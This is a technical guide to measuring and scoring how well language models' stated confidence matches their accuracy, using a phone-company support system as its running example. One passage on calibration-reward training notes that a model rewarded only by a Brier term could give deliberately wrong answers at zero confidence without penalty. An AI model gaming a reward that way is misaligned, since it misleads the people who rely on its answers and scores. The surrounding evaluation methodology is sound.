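An easy way to find errors in an answer key is to recheck the questions where the system was confident but marked wrong. However, correcting only these errors will overstate the system's accuracy, because some wrong answers may also have been marked right. The company should also recheck a random sample of the answers marked right.

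### Token probabilities

The four main ways to obtain a confidence are token probabilities, a verbal report, agreement among repeated answers, and a range with a stated chance of containing the truth. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods, all of them versions of the first three.

For a multiple-choice question, the tester can use the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. A written answer has several tokens, so the tester has to combine their probabilities. Kim and Kang use the geometric mean, which does not automatically lower the confidence for long answers. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, their product is 0.36, and its cube root gives a confidence of 0.71. In a third method, P(True), the tester shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.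 *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) obtains this probability by requesting the 20 most probable tokens and their log-probabilities.

All three require a provider that returns token probabilities. The first two add almost nothing to the cost of the answer, and P(True) takes one more short request.

Token probabilities depend heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang took answers from five open models with seven to nine billion parameters and measured the probabilities of the same answers after different prompts. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one also rose, from 57% to 76%. A cut-off chosen under one prompt is therefore unsafe to use with another.

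Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also distorts the probabilities. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to explain why. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the best prediction for every toss is "heads". A model rewarded for correct predictions should therefore put all its probability on "heads", which no longer matches the 70% frequency. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, measured the effect in six open models. In the smaller Qwen3 model, post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy from 68% to 73% but also raised calibration error from 0.04 to 0.24.

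Another problem is that one answer can have many wordings. A model might give a probability of 0.5 to "£40" and 0.4 to "forty pounds". The total probability for that fee is 0.9, but neither wording has a probability above 0.5. The tester can add up the probabilities of equivalent wordings, or offer lettered options so that each answer can be given in only one way. Wagner and Abend point out that adding the probabilities is difficult with replies such as "probably heads", which is neither the same answer as "heads" nor a different one.

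Models that reason at length before answering cause the opposite problem. Once a model has written "so she owes £40", it is almost certain to give £40 as its final answer, because it only has to copy the number. The high probability of that token shows only that the answer follows from the reasoning, which may be wrong. P(True) may have the same problem if the reasoning is still in the model's context.

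### Verbal confidence

Asking a system for its confidence needs no special access and uses only a few extra tokens. If the system picks from a list of phrases, the tester has to turn them into numbers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried using a survey in which 123 people gave the probability each phrase suggested to them, and also tried using how often answers given with each phrase were right on a separate set of questions.

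The main weakness of verbal confidence is that systems use only a few values, mostly high ones. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests of small Qwen2.5 models, 13,121 of 15,000 stated confidences were 90 or higher. Larger models can do the same. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. On one set of 123 such answers, its confidence averaged 98.5 and it was right 83% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 used a wider range of values. Claude Opus 4.6 also did so on ConfidenceBench, where it tended to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. On the same benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave almost every answer a confidence of either about 25% or at least 80%.

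If token probabilities are available, they can recover some of the detail that rounding hides. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model write its confidence as a decimal, and reads the probability P(d) of each digit d that could follow "0.". The confidence is then

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05),

where 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its interval. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.6, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, its confidence is 0.88, although it would most likely have written 0.9.

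Verbal confidence also depends on the form of the request. Ghosh and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, then for one of five phrases. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.13, where 1 would mean the same order. A company that switches from numbers to phrases should test the phrases as a new measure.

### Agreement among repeated answers

To measure agreement, a tester asks the same question several times, with enough randomness in token selection for the answers to vary. The tester then groups answers that mean the same and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers give a fee of £40, the confidence in £40 is 70%. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses the sizes of all the groups. It is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread across groups.

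This works with any system that returns text, but ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer. Taking more may add little, since Tian and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in calibration when they used 20 samples instead of 10 with GPT-3.5. Ten samples also produce only multiples of 10%, and mistakes in grouping the answers count as disagreement. The method fails worst when the system makes the same mistake every time. If the system has misread the clause about fees, it may give the same wrong answer ten times and get a confidence of 100%.

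### A range with a stated chance

When the answer is a quantity, the tester can ask for a low and a high value with, for example, a 90% chance that the true value lies between them. The phone company could do this for how many days it takes to move a customer's number to another network. The tester fixes the confidence in advance, and the width of the range shows how unsure the system is. Over many questions, about 90% of the ranges should contain the true value.

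Ranges need only text and are almost as easy to collect as a single number, but a system can do well on the share that contain the truth by giving useless ranges. For example, it could give nine ranges of "0 to 10,000 days" and one of "3 to 3 days", and about 90% would contain the truth. The tester therefore has to record the width of each range too. Ranges also don't work for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a customer may leave early.

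### Which method works best

In 2023, Tian and colleagues concluded that asking a model to state its confidence was usually better than using its probabilities. Several of the companies did not provide token probabilities, so the researchers estimated these from ten samples. Their result therefore compares stated confidence with agreement among samples. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.02, against 0.08 for its estimated probabilities. Asking for several guesses, each with its own probability, helped on some tests. On science questions, GPT-3.5's error fell from 0.23 with one guess to 0.07 with four.

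Ghosh and colleagues made a similar comparison on 842 questions. After recalibration, verbal confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement (0.04 against 0.07), but agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Verbal confidence had done well on calibration mainly by staying close to the average accuracy of 28%, so agreement would have been more useful for deciding which answers staff should check. The largest model tested had seven billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for current models.

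Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found verbal percentages much worse calibrated than P(True) in all six post-trained models. Their test put verbal confidence at a disadvantage, because the models had to rate all four options for each question and three of them were wrong. A model that gives 90% for every answer does very badly on this test, but may do tolerably when it rates only its own best answer. Such comparisons can also depend on the prompt. In 8 of Kim and Kang's 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt used to read the token probabilities reversed which method had the lower calibration error.

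According to the review in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), better instructions do not reliably fix overconfidence, but combining verbal confidence with repeated samples can help. The phone company could sensibly collect verbal confidence for every answer and measure agreement between repeated samples for a random few hundred, then check whether agreement improves on verbal confidence enough to justify the extra sampling.

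### When to ask

A confidence given before the answer is a judgement about the question. It can save an agent from starting a long task it will probably fail, but it can't reflect difficulties the agent meets along the way. A model that reasons in writing first may work out the answer in its reasoning and then rate that answer, so the tester can't be sure that the model judged its confidence before answering.

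A model asked for its confidence with its answer, or afterwards, can judge that particular answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes evidence that a model forms its confidence while writing the answer and retrieves it when asked. Even so, the timing can affect the results. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for one guess on TriviaQA, its calibration error was 0.07 when it gave its confidence with the answer and 0.13 when it did so in a second message. With two guesses, the difference almost disappeared. For agents, asking afterwards has a clear advantage, because failed searches and error messages are evidence about whether the task went well. Rabanser and colleagues asked at the end and let the agent see its whole record of the task.

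A request for confidence after the model has answered can come in the same conversation or a fresh one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models' stated confidence was about 18 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as their own. Putting the answer into a fresh conversation, as if the user had suggested it, should therefore reduce overconfidence, but it may not remove it. Kim and Kang did not tell their models who had written an answer, and the models were still about four points more confident in their own wrong answers than in wrong answers from other models.

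The company should normally ask for the confidence at the point where the system will use it. If the system will hand over a question based on the confidence it gives with its answer, the company should test that number rather than one collected in a fresh conversation.

If the company wants to know whether confidence explains the decision to hand over, it can collect an answer and a confidence without offering an option to abstain, then ask the question again in a fresh conversation with the option added, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If the system can already see the option when it reports its confidence, it may decide to abstain and then report 40% because this fits the decision. Confidence and abstention will then match perfectly, but the company can't tell which came first. A system that abstains also often gives no answer, so there is nothing for its confidence to refer to.

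Separate requests can reveal a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and its decision to answer or pass, which a combined request might hide. Ghosh and colleagues also offered their models one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. Under this rule, answering scores better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

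### A prompt and a record

The phone company could use this prompt for the stage before any option to hand over appears:

> Use the contract below to answer the customer's question that precedes it. Answer in one sentence, even if you are unsure. Then estimate the probability that your answer is correct, as a whole number from 0 to 100. Low numbers are allowed. An answer is correct if an experienced member of staff who checked it against the contract would agree with all of it. About 70% of the answers you rate 70 should be correct. Reply in exactly two lines, beginning the first with "Answer:" and the second with "Probability:".

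Limiting the reply to one sentence makes it more likely to contain a single claim that staff can mark right or wrong. Staff will use the definition of "correct" to mark replies. Systems tend to round their confidence, so the prompt invites any whole number, though some will round anyway.

The company should keep one record for each reply, with at least these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
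| Question and its set | No. 147, final test |
| Kind of question | Leaving early, hard |
| System, version and date | Support system 2.3, 5 October 2026 |
| Prompt and settings | Prompt 4, default randomness, run 1 of 10 |
| Full reply | The text exactly as received |
| Answer | "She can leave without a fee." |
| Verbal confidence | 85 |
| Token-probability confidence | 0.91, geometric mean, read under prompt 4 |
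| Agreement | 7 of 10 |
| Correct answer and its source | Fee of £40, clause 12 |
| Grade and grader | Wrong, member of staff |
| Status | Answered, refused or unreadable |

Keeping the full reply is useful because programs that extract the stated probability can fail. In one of Kim and Kang's tests, about 10% of the replies were unusable, often because a long answer reached the length limit before the model stated its probability.

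Leaving out refusals would make a system that refuses the hardest questions look better than it is. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave each refusal a random answer and a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. That doesn't work for written answers, where a guess has no fixed chance of being right, so the company should report how many replies were missing and on which kinds of question. It should also note the reason for each refusal. Most refusals in ConfidenceBench came on questions about single words from books, and most of those were due to copyright rather than doubt about the answer.

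## Scoring confidence against correctness

Suppose the phone company now has a record of its system's answers to 100 test questions, each with a confidence and a grade. The system gave 50 answers a confidence of 90%, and 40 of them were right. It gave 30 answers a confidence of 70%, and 21 were right. It gave 20 answers a confidence of 50%, and 5 were right. In total, 66 answers were right, while the system's average confidence was 76%.

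Testers usually score confidence against correctness with expected calibration error, the Brier score or AUROC. Each measure leaves something out, so a system can score well on any one of them even when its confidence has a serious fault.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, finds the gap in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

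ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence. The company's three groups have gaps of 0.10, 0 and 0.25, so the error is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.10.

The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so an error of 0.10 could come from overconfidence or underconfidence. The company should also report average confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.10 here and shows overconfidence.

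The result can also depend on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a system gives 50 answers a confidence of 82% and gets 46 right, then gives another 50 a confidence of 98% and gets 44 right. If the tester puts all 100 in one group, confidence and accuracy both average 90%, so the error is zero. With one group for each confidence level, the error is 0.10. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) used ten groups of equal width and an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%.

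### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between each confidence and the result:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − y_i)²

Here c_i is the confidence in answer i, and y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A right answer given with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81. The company's three groups add 8.5, 6.3 and 5.0, for a total of 19.8, so the score is 0.198.

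The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a system gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually assigns to an answer being right. Lower scores are better. If the system assigns a probability of 70%, its expected score is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. A score based on the plain distance between the reported probability and the outcome, instead of the squared distance, would reward the system for exaggerating. Its expected score would be 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

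The drawback is that one number mixes several things. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. For the company's test, they are

0.198 = 0.0175 − 0.0439 + 0.2244

The first part is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. The second, which lowers the score, measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy. The third is 0.66 × 0.34 and depends only on the share of answers that are right. It is often the largest part, so an accurate system can get a good Brier score even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 95% of the time and reports 95% confidence for every answer scores 0.0475, far better than the phone company's system.

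### AUROC

AUROC measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means confidence does no better than chance. The company's 66 right and 34 wrong answers make 2,244 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,275 of them, and the two tie in 664. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,275 + 332) / 2,244, or about 0.72.

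The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) describes the curve for language models as a plot of the share of right answers above a cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. If the phone company's system hands over everything below 90%, it keeps 61% of its right answers and 29% of its wrong ones. If it hands over everything below 70%, it keeps 92% of its right answers and 56% of its wrong ones. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.72 again.

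AUROC uses only the order of the confidences, so it can't detect miscalibration. It also covers every cut-off, while the company will use only one or two, so two systems with the same AUROC can differ a good deal at the cut-offs the company uses.

### A perfect calibration error with useless confidence

The table compares four ways of reporting confidence in the same 100 answers.

| Confidence reported | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
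|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 70% or 50%, as in the test | 0.10 | 0.198 | 0.72 |
| 80%, 70% or 25%, after correction | 0 | 0.181 | 0.72 |
| 66% for every answer | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| 100% if right, 99% if wrong | 0.34 | 0.333 | 1.00 |

A system that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence has no calibration error, because all its answers fall into one group whose confidence and accuracy are both 66%. Its AUROC is 0.50, because every correct answer has the same confidence as every incorrect one. Anyone who compared systems by calibration error alone would choose it over the company's current system.

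The last row is the 100/99 system from the first section. It has the worst Brier score of the four, although its AUROC is perfect. Recalibration, in the second row, improves the calibration error and the Brier score but leaves AUROC unchanged.

The current system's Brier score is 0.198, only 0.026 better than the 0.224 of the average-reporting system, which always reports 66%. Without that comparison, a company has little idea whether 0.198 is good. Accuracy, calibration error, the Brier score and AUROC are all easy to calculate from the same record, so there is no good reason to report only one.

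### How much could be chance

The company found that 40 of the 50 answers given at 90% confidence were right, or 80%. The standard error of this figure is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 0.057. Two standard errors either side gives a range from about 69% to 91%, which just includes 90%. The system is probably overconfident in this group, because a system with a true rate of 90% would get 40 or fewer right in only about one in 40 such tests. But the size of the gap is very uncertain. To halve the standard error, the company would need 200 answers at this confidence.

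Chance also inflates calibration error in small tests, because the formula counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as positive, so chance gaps in different groups don't cancel. A perfectly calibrated system that reported 90%, 70% and 50% on the same numbers of questions would have an average calibration error of about 0.05, and would rarely score zero. Chance alone would therefore produce about half of the company's 0.10. Using more groups increases this effect, since each group contains fewer answers.

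The standard error of the company's AUROC is about 0.05, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.82. If the system had the same AUROC on a test twice as long but got 190 of the 200 questions right, the standard error would rise to about 0.07, because there would be only ten wrong answers.

### Discrimination depends on skill

A high AUROC may just mean that a system is good at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains why. Suppose the company's system has to say, yes or no, whether each customer may leave early without a fee. The theory treats each judgement as a reading of the evidence. The readings cluster around a high value when the right answer is yes and around a low one when it is no. The clusters overlap, so some readings are misleading. The system answers yes whenever the reading is above a cut-off.

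The distance between the centres of the two clusters, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). A tester can calculate it from the answers:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The system answers yes for a share H of the customers who may leave early and a share F of the other customers. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. If H is 84% and F is 16%, the positions are about +1 and −1, and d′, the difference between them, is about 2.

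Suppose the system's confidence depends on how far the reading is from the cut-off. If d′ is large, most right answers come from readings far from the cut-off and most errors come from readings only just on the wrong side, so confidence separates the two well. It separates them less well if d′ is small, because right and wrong answers then both come mostly from readings near the cut-off. A system that made perfect use of its evidence and favoured neither answer would have an AUROC of about 0.66 if d′ were 1 and about 0.90 if d′ were 3, even though it would be equally good at judging its own answers in both cases.

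In 2012 Maniscalco and Lau proposed a measure that allows for this, called meta-d′. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings the tester recorded. An ideal observer is an imaginary system that uses all its evidence when rating its confidence. To find meta-d′, a program searches for the value that makes the recorded ratings for right and wrong answers most probable. If a system has a d′ of 3, but its ratings look like those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 2, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.67.

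A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a ratio below 1 means they lose some of it. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) interprets a ratio above 1 as confidence that carries more information than expected. This can happen if a system gets more evidence after giving its answer but before rating it.

### Three models on three tasks

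Servajean and Servajean measured the ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. The widths of the published intervals are consistent with these counts; with a tenth as many sentences, the intervals would have been about three times as wide.

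| Model | Positive or negative | Speech or writing | Missing "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 (d′ 3.24) | 0.87 (d′ 2.31) | 0.83 (d′ 2.84) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.69 (d′ 3.24) | 0.65 (d′ 2.52) | 0.71 (d′ 1.26) |
| Mistral-Medium-2508 | 0.90 (d′ 3.27) | 0.77 (d′ 2.30) | 0.69 (d′ 1.24) |

All nine ratios are clearly below 1, so every model's confidence ratings reflected only part of the evidence behind its answers. In the first task, DeepSeek's ratio was much lower than the other two models' ratios, and this difference can't come from skill because the three models were almost equally skilled.

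In the third task, by contrast, GPT-5's meta-d′ was 2.35, against 0.89 for DeepSeek and 0.86 for Mistral, so its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones far better. But GPT-5 was also more than twice as good at noticing a missing "the". Its ratio of meta-d′ to d′ was therefore only somewhat higher, and Servajean and Servajean considered the difference too uncertain to call practically important. GPT-5 could also reason before answering, an advantage DeepSeek lacked because its reasoning mode was off.

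Mistral's ratio fell from 0.90 to 0.69 between tasks. A company therefore can't measure the ratio on one kind of question and assume it applies to others. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* mentions a similar result by Cacioli, who found large differences between areas of knowledge within each of four models.

### What meta-d′ assumes

The standard method needs a task with two possible answers, and assumes that the readings for the two answers follow normal curves with the same spread. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) fits a model that allows the spreads to differ, and suggests comparing meta-d′ with that model's measure of skill. Servajean and Servajean also point out that recent work has challenged the belief that the ratio is completely independent of skill and of a system's general level of confidence.

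The rating scale also affects the ratio. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), describes experiments by Dai in which models rated their confidence from 0 to 100. More than 75% of the ratings fell on three values, and a scale from 0 to 20 consistently raised the ratio. A low ratio may therefore partly reflect a poor scale.

Most of the phone company's questions need a written answer, so the method doesn't fit them directly. The company could turn some into yes-or-no questions, but it would then be measuring a slightly different task.

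According to Liu and colleagues, Cacioli found that AUROC and the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ could rank models in exactly opposite orders, and recommended models with a high ratio for any use that depends on confidence. This seems the wrong advice for a company choosing between systems. Suppose one system has a d′ of 3 and a ratio of 0.6, and another has a d′ of 1.2 and a ratio of 1. The first is more accurate, and its confidence is also better at separating right answers from wrong ones, because its meta-d′ is 1.8 and the second's is 1.2. The ratio is more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model's confidence could improve without the model getting better at the task.

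### How recent models score

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The table gives accuracy followed by confidence for four of the models on three of the sets.

| Model | Science | Reading | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% / 92% | 93% / 79% | 36% / 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% / 92% | 99% / 83% | 45% / 71% |
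| OpenAI o3 | 98% / 83% | 98% / 76% | 97% / 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% / 95% | 99% / 93% | 97% / 98% |

The models were mostly underconfident on questions that were easy for them. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were very overconfident on the logic puzzles, but o3 was underconfident on them because they were easy for it. The overall gap between 88% average confidence and 79% accuracy therefore depends on how many hard questions the researchers included. If they had used only the science and reading questions, they would have found underconfidence.

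Psychologists have long seen the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval, in which they could vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same. One question is about an American man who has lived to at least 25. The model estimates the age at which he will die and gives the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers could compare each stated confidence with the actual probability from official US life tables, instead of with a single right or wrong result.

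When the estimate had to be within one year, the models reported 34.2% confidence on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the actual probability was 92.0%.

LifeEval also comes close to holding skill constant. The best possible estimates would be right 56.8% of the time, and ten of the 11 models scored between 53% and 55%. But their calibration errors ranged from 0.025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.267 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence hardly changed with difficulty. The five models that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models had an average error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

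Some of the reasoning models may have done well because they recalled the life tables. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4, one of the 11 models, judge whether each answer drew on specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of this in more than 70% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and in half of o3's. The hard-easy effect remained in answers with no such evidence, but each of these three models had at most 45 such answers. Recall can't explain all the good results, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a calibration error of only 0.040 and just one of its answers showed strong evidence of recall.

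The figures for the logic puzzles are less certain because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This reduced the set from 230 puzzles to 86, and those 86 may not be typical.

Some newer models are still overconfident, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results in the previous section show. More reasoning does not always help either. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning raised accuracy but made models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. That study used only tasks with digits, so its findings may not apply to customers' questions.

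### Checking the test itself

*The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five short tasks with 78 questions in total. The scores date from April 2026. In one task, models answered 24 questions and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Oliveira considered calibration error unreliable with so few questions, so the score was the correlation between confidence and correctness, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Another task had 12 factual questions, and its score combined the Brier score with penalties for giving every answer nearly the same confidence.

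Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest of the eight on the first of these tasks (88) and lowest on the second (41). On the 12 factual questions, it reported 100% confidence eleven times and 95% once, and the scoring program marked eight answers right. If a company had told it to hand over any answer with confidence below 80%, it would have handed over none of its wrong answers.

Oliveira set a standard for reliability before collecting data from 69 people. Their results had to agree at least 90% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance, had to be at least 0.25. None of the five tasks met both conditions, and four met neither. The task with 12 factual questions came closest, with 83% agreement and an alpha of 0.66. The task on which Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 had 54% agreement and an alpha of 0.02.

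Oliveira attributes the low figures mainly to unclear marking rules. However, the figures appear to measure whether different people got the same questions right, and people can differ in this because they know different things, even when the marking is perfect. The standard may therefore have been a poor check on the marking. A better check would be to have two people mark the same answers independently.

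There are more direct reasons for caution. The program marked Gemini 2.5 Flash wrong on the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics because it included a middle initial that the answer key left out. Oliveira also chose the penalty cut-offs after seeing the eight models' results, and without any penalties Gemini 2.5 Flash would have scored 60 on the factual questions instead of 41. The scores of 88 and 41 are also on different scales, since a model that reports the same confidence for every answer gets about 50 on the first task however often it is right.

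Gemini 2.5 Flash reported nearly the same confidence for its answers to the 12 factual questions. This observation is still solid because anyone can check it in the replies without relying on the scoring. The conclusion that the model has a 47-point gap between two kinds of self-knowledge is much less certain.

### Training with the Brier score

Developers can also use these scores to train models. In ordinary reinforcement learning on questions with known answers, a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a certain answer, so the model has no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier term, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the confidence the model states, the reward is

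reward = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q. The expected reward is highest when q equals p, and it is then p². With accurately reported confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.09. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability of being right.

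The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier term alone, a model could give a deliberately wrong answer, report 0% confidence and receive no penalty, while an honest answer at 60% confidence would receive an average penalty of 0.24. Some other proper scoring rules fail even with the reward for correctness. The logarithmic score, for example, has no upper limit on its penalty, and the honest answer at 60% would still score lower than the deliberately wrong one.

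Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They tested it on more of these questions and on six other sets it had not trained on, including mathematics and trivia.

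| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary rewards | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's calibration error and Brier score on HotpotQA were both 0.37, the same as its share of wrong answers. A model that always reported 100% confidence would get the same results, so ordinary training seems to have removed nearly all the information from the model's confidence. Training with the Brier term prevented this with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the model trained this way had a Brier score of 0.21, only a little better than the 0.235 it would have got by always reporting 62%.

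On the unfamiliar sets, training with the Brier term roughly halved the original model's calibration error, from 0.40 to 0.21, which is still seven times the error on HotpotQA. Ordinary training increased the error. AUROC hardly changed between the familiar and unfamiliar questions, so the model could still rank its answers about as well, but its confidence scores were no longer accurate. If the phone company used a model trained with the Brier term, it would probably have to recalibrate the model's confidence on its own graded questions before setting a cut-off for handing questions over.

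## Setting up a threshold test

A threshold test shows whether a system changes which questions it answers when errors become more or less serious. The tester gives the system the same questions several times, changes the decision threshold each time, and records which ones it answers. The phone company knows from its 100 test questions how often its system is right at each level of confidence, but not whether the system will use that confidence to decide when to answer.

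### From points to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns nothing and a wrong answer loses L points. If an answer has probability p of being right, the system can expect to earn

p − (1 − p) × L

by giving it. This is better than the zero points for abstaining whenever p is greater than L/(1 + L). To set a threshold of t, the tester therefore chooses

L = t/(1 − t)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, proposed adding this rule to the instructions of ordinary tests, but it mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2 points. A penalty of 2 sets a threshold of about 67%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, gives the correct figure of 3.

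The same reasoning works for any three payoffs, as long as a right answer is better than abstaining and abstaining is better than a wrong answer. If these are worth r, a and w, answering pays when

p > (a − w)/(r − w)

Suppose a right answer costs the phone company nothing, a handover costs £5 of an employee's time and a wrong answer costs £20. The threshold is then (−5 + 20)/(0 + 20), or 75%. If a fine raises the cost of a wrong answer to £50, the threshold rises to 90%.

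Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the threshold unchanged. A tester can therefore set a threshold of 75% either by deducting 3 points for an error, or by deducting nothing for an error and giving 0.75 points for abstaining.

### When guessing always pays

On a multiple-choice question, a low threshold may never justify abstaining. If exactly one of four options is right, their probabilities add up to 100%, so the most likely option has at least a 25% chance. Even random guessing therefore gains points on average if the threshold is 20%. With k options, abstaining can only improve the expected score if the threshold is above 1/k, which means a penalty of more than 1/(k − 1) points. For four options, the penalty must be more than a third of a point.

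A system that answers every four-option question at a threshold of 20% is behaving correctly, because even a blind guess has a 25% chance of being right. A tester who counts this as a failure to abstain has designed the test wrongly. Written answers have no such minimum, because a blind guess at a customer's fee is almost certain to be wrong.

### Three ways to give the instruction

The tester can give the system the threshold, the payoffs, or a description of what is at stake. The system has a different amount to work out in each case.

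| Instruction | Example | What the system has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threshold | "Answer only if your answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. Otherwise, reply 'Pass'." | Estimate its chance of being right and compare it with 75% |
| Stated payoffs | "A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and 'Pass' earns 0. Aim for the highest expected score." | Work out the threshold as well |
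| Description of the stakes | "If you are wrong, the customer may lose money that we have to pay back. If you reply 'Pass', a colleague spends a few minutes on the question." | Judge how bad an error is compared with a handover, then work out the threshold |

A stated threshold is the best place to start, because it leaves the fewest explanations for a failure. If the system follows a stated threshold but ignores the equivalent payoffs, it may have got the arithmetic wrong, or it may not have tried to maximise its points. The points have no real consequences, and the rule above applies only to a system that tries to maximise them.

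The wording of the payoffs also affects how much the system has to infer. If abstaining earns 0.75 points and an error earns nothing, the threshold is also 0.75. If an error instead carries a penalty of 3 points, the system has to calculate the threshold of 3/4. Kalai and colleagues rewarded abstaining in their 2026 experiments because that incentive is easier to understand, and a small comparison suggested that penalties gave similar results. The sample instruction in their preprint states both the threshold and the penalty, so it can't show whether a model can work out one from the other.

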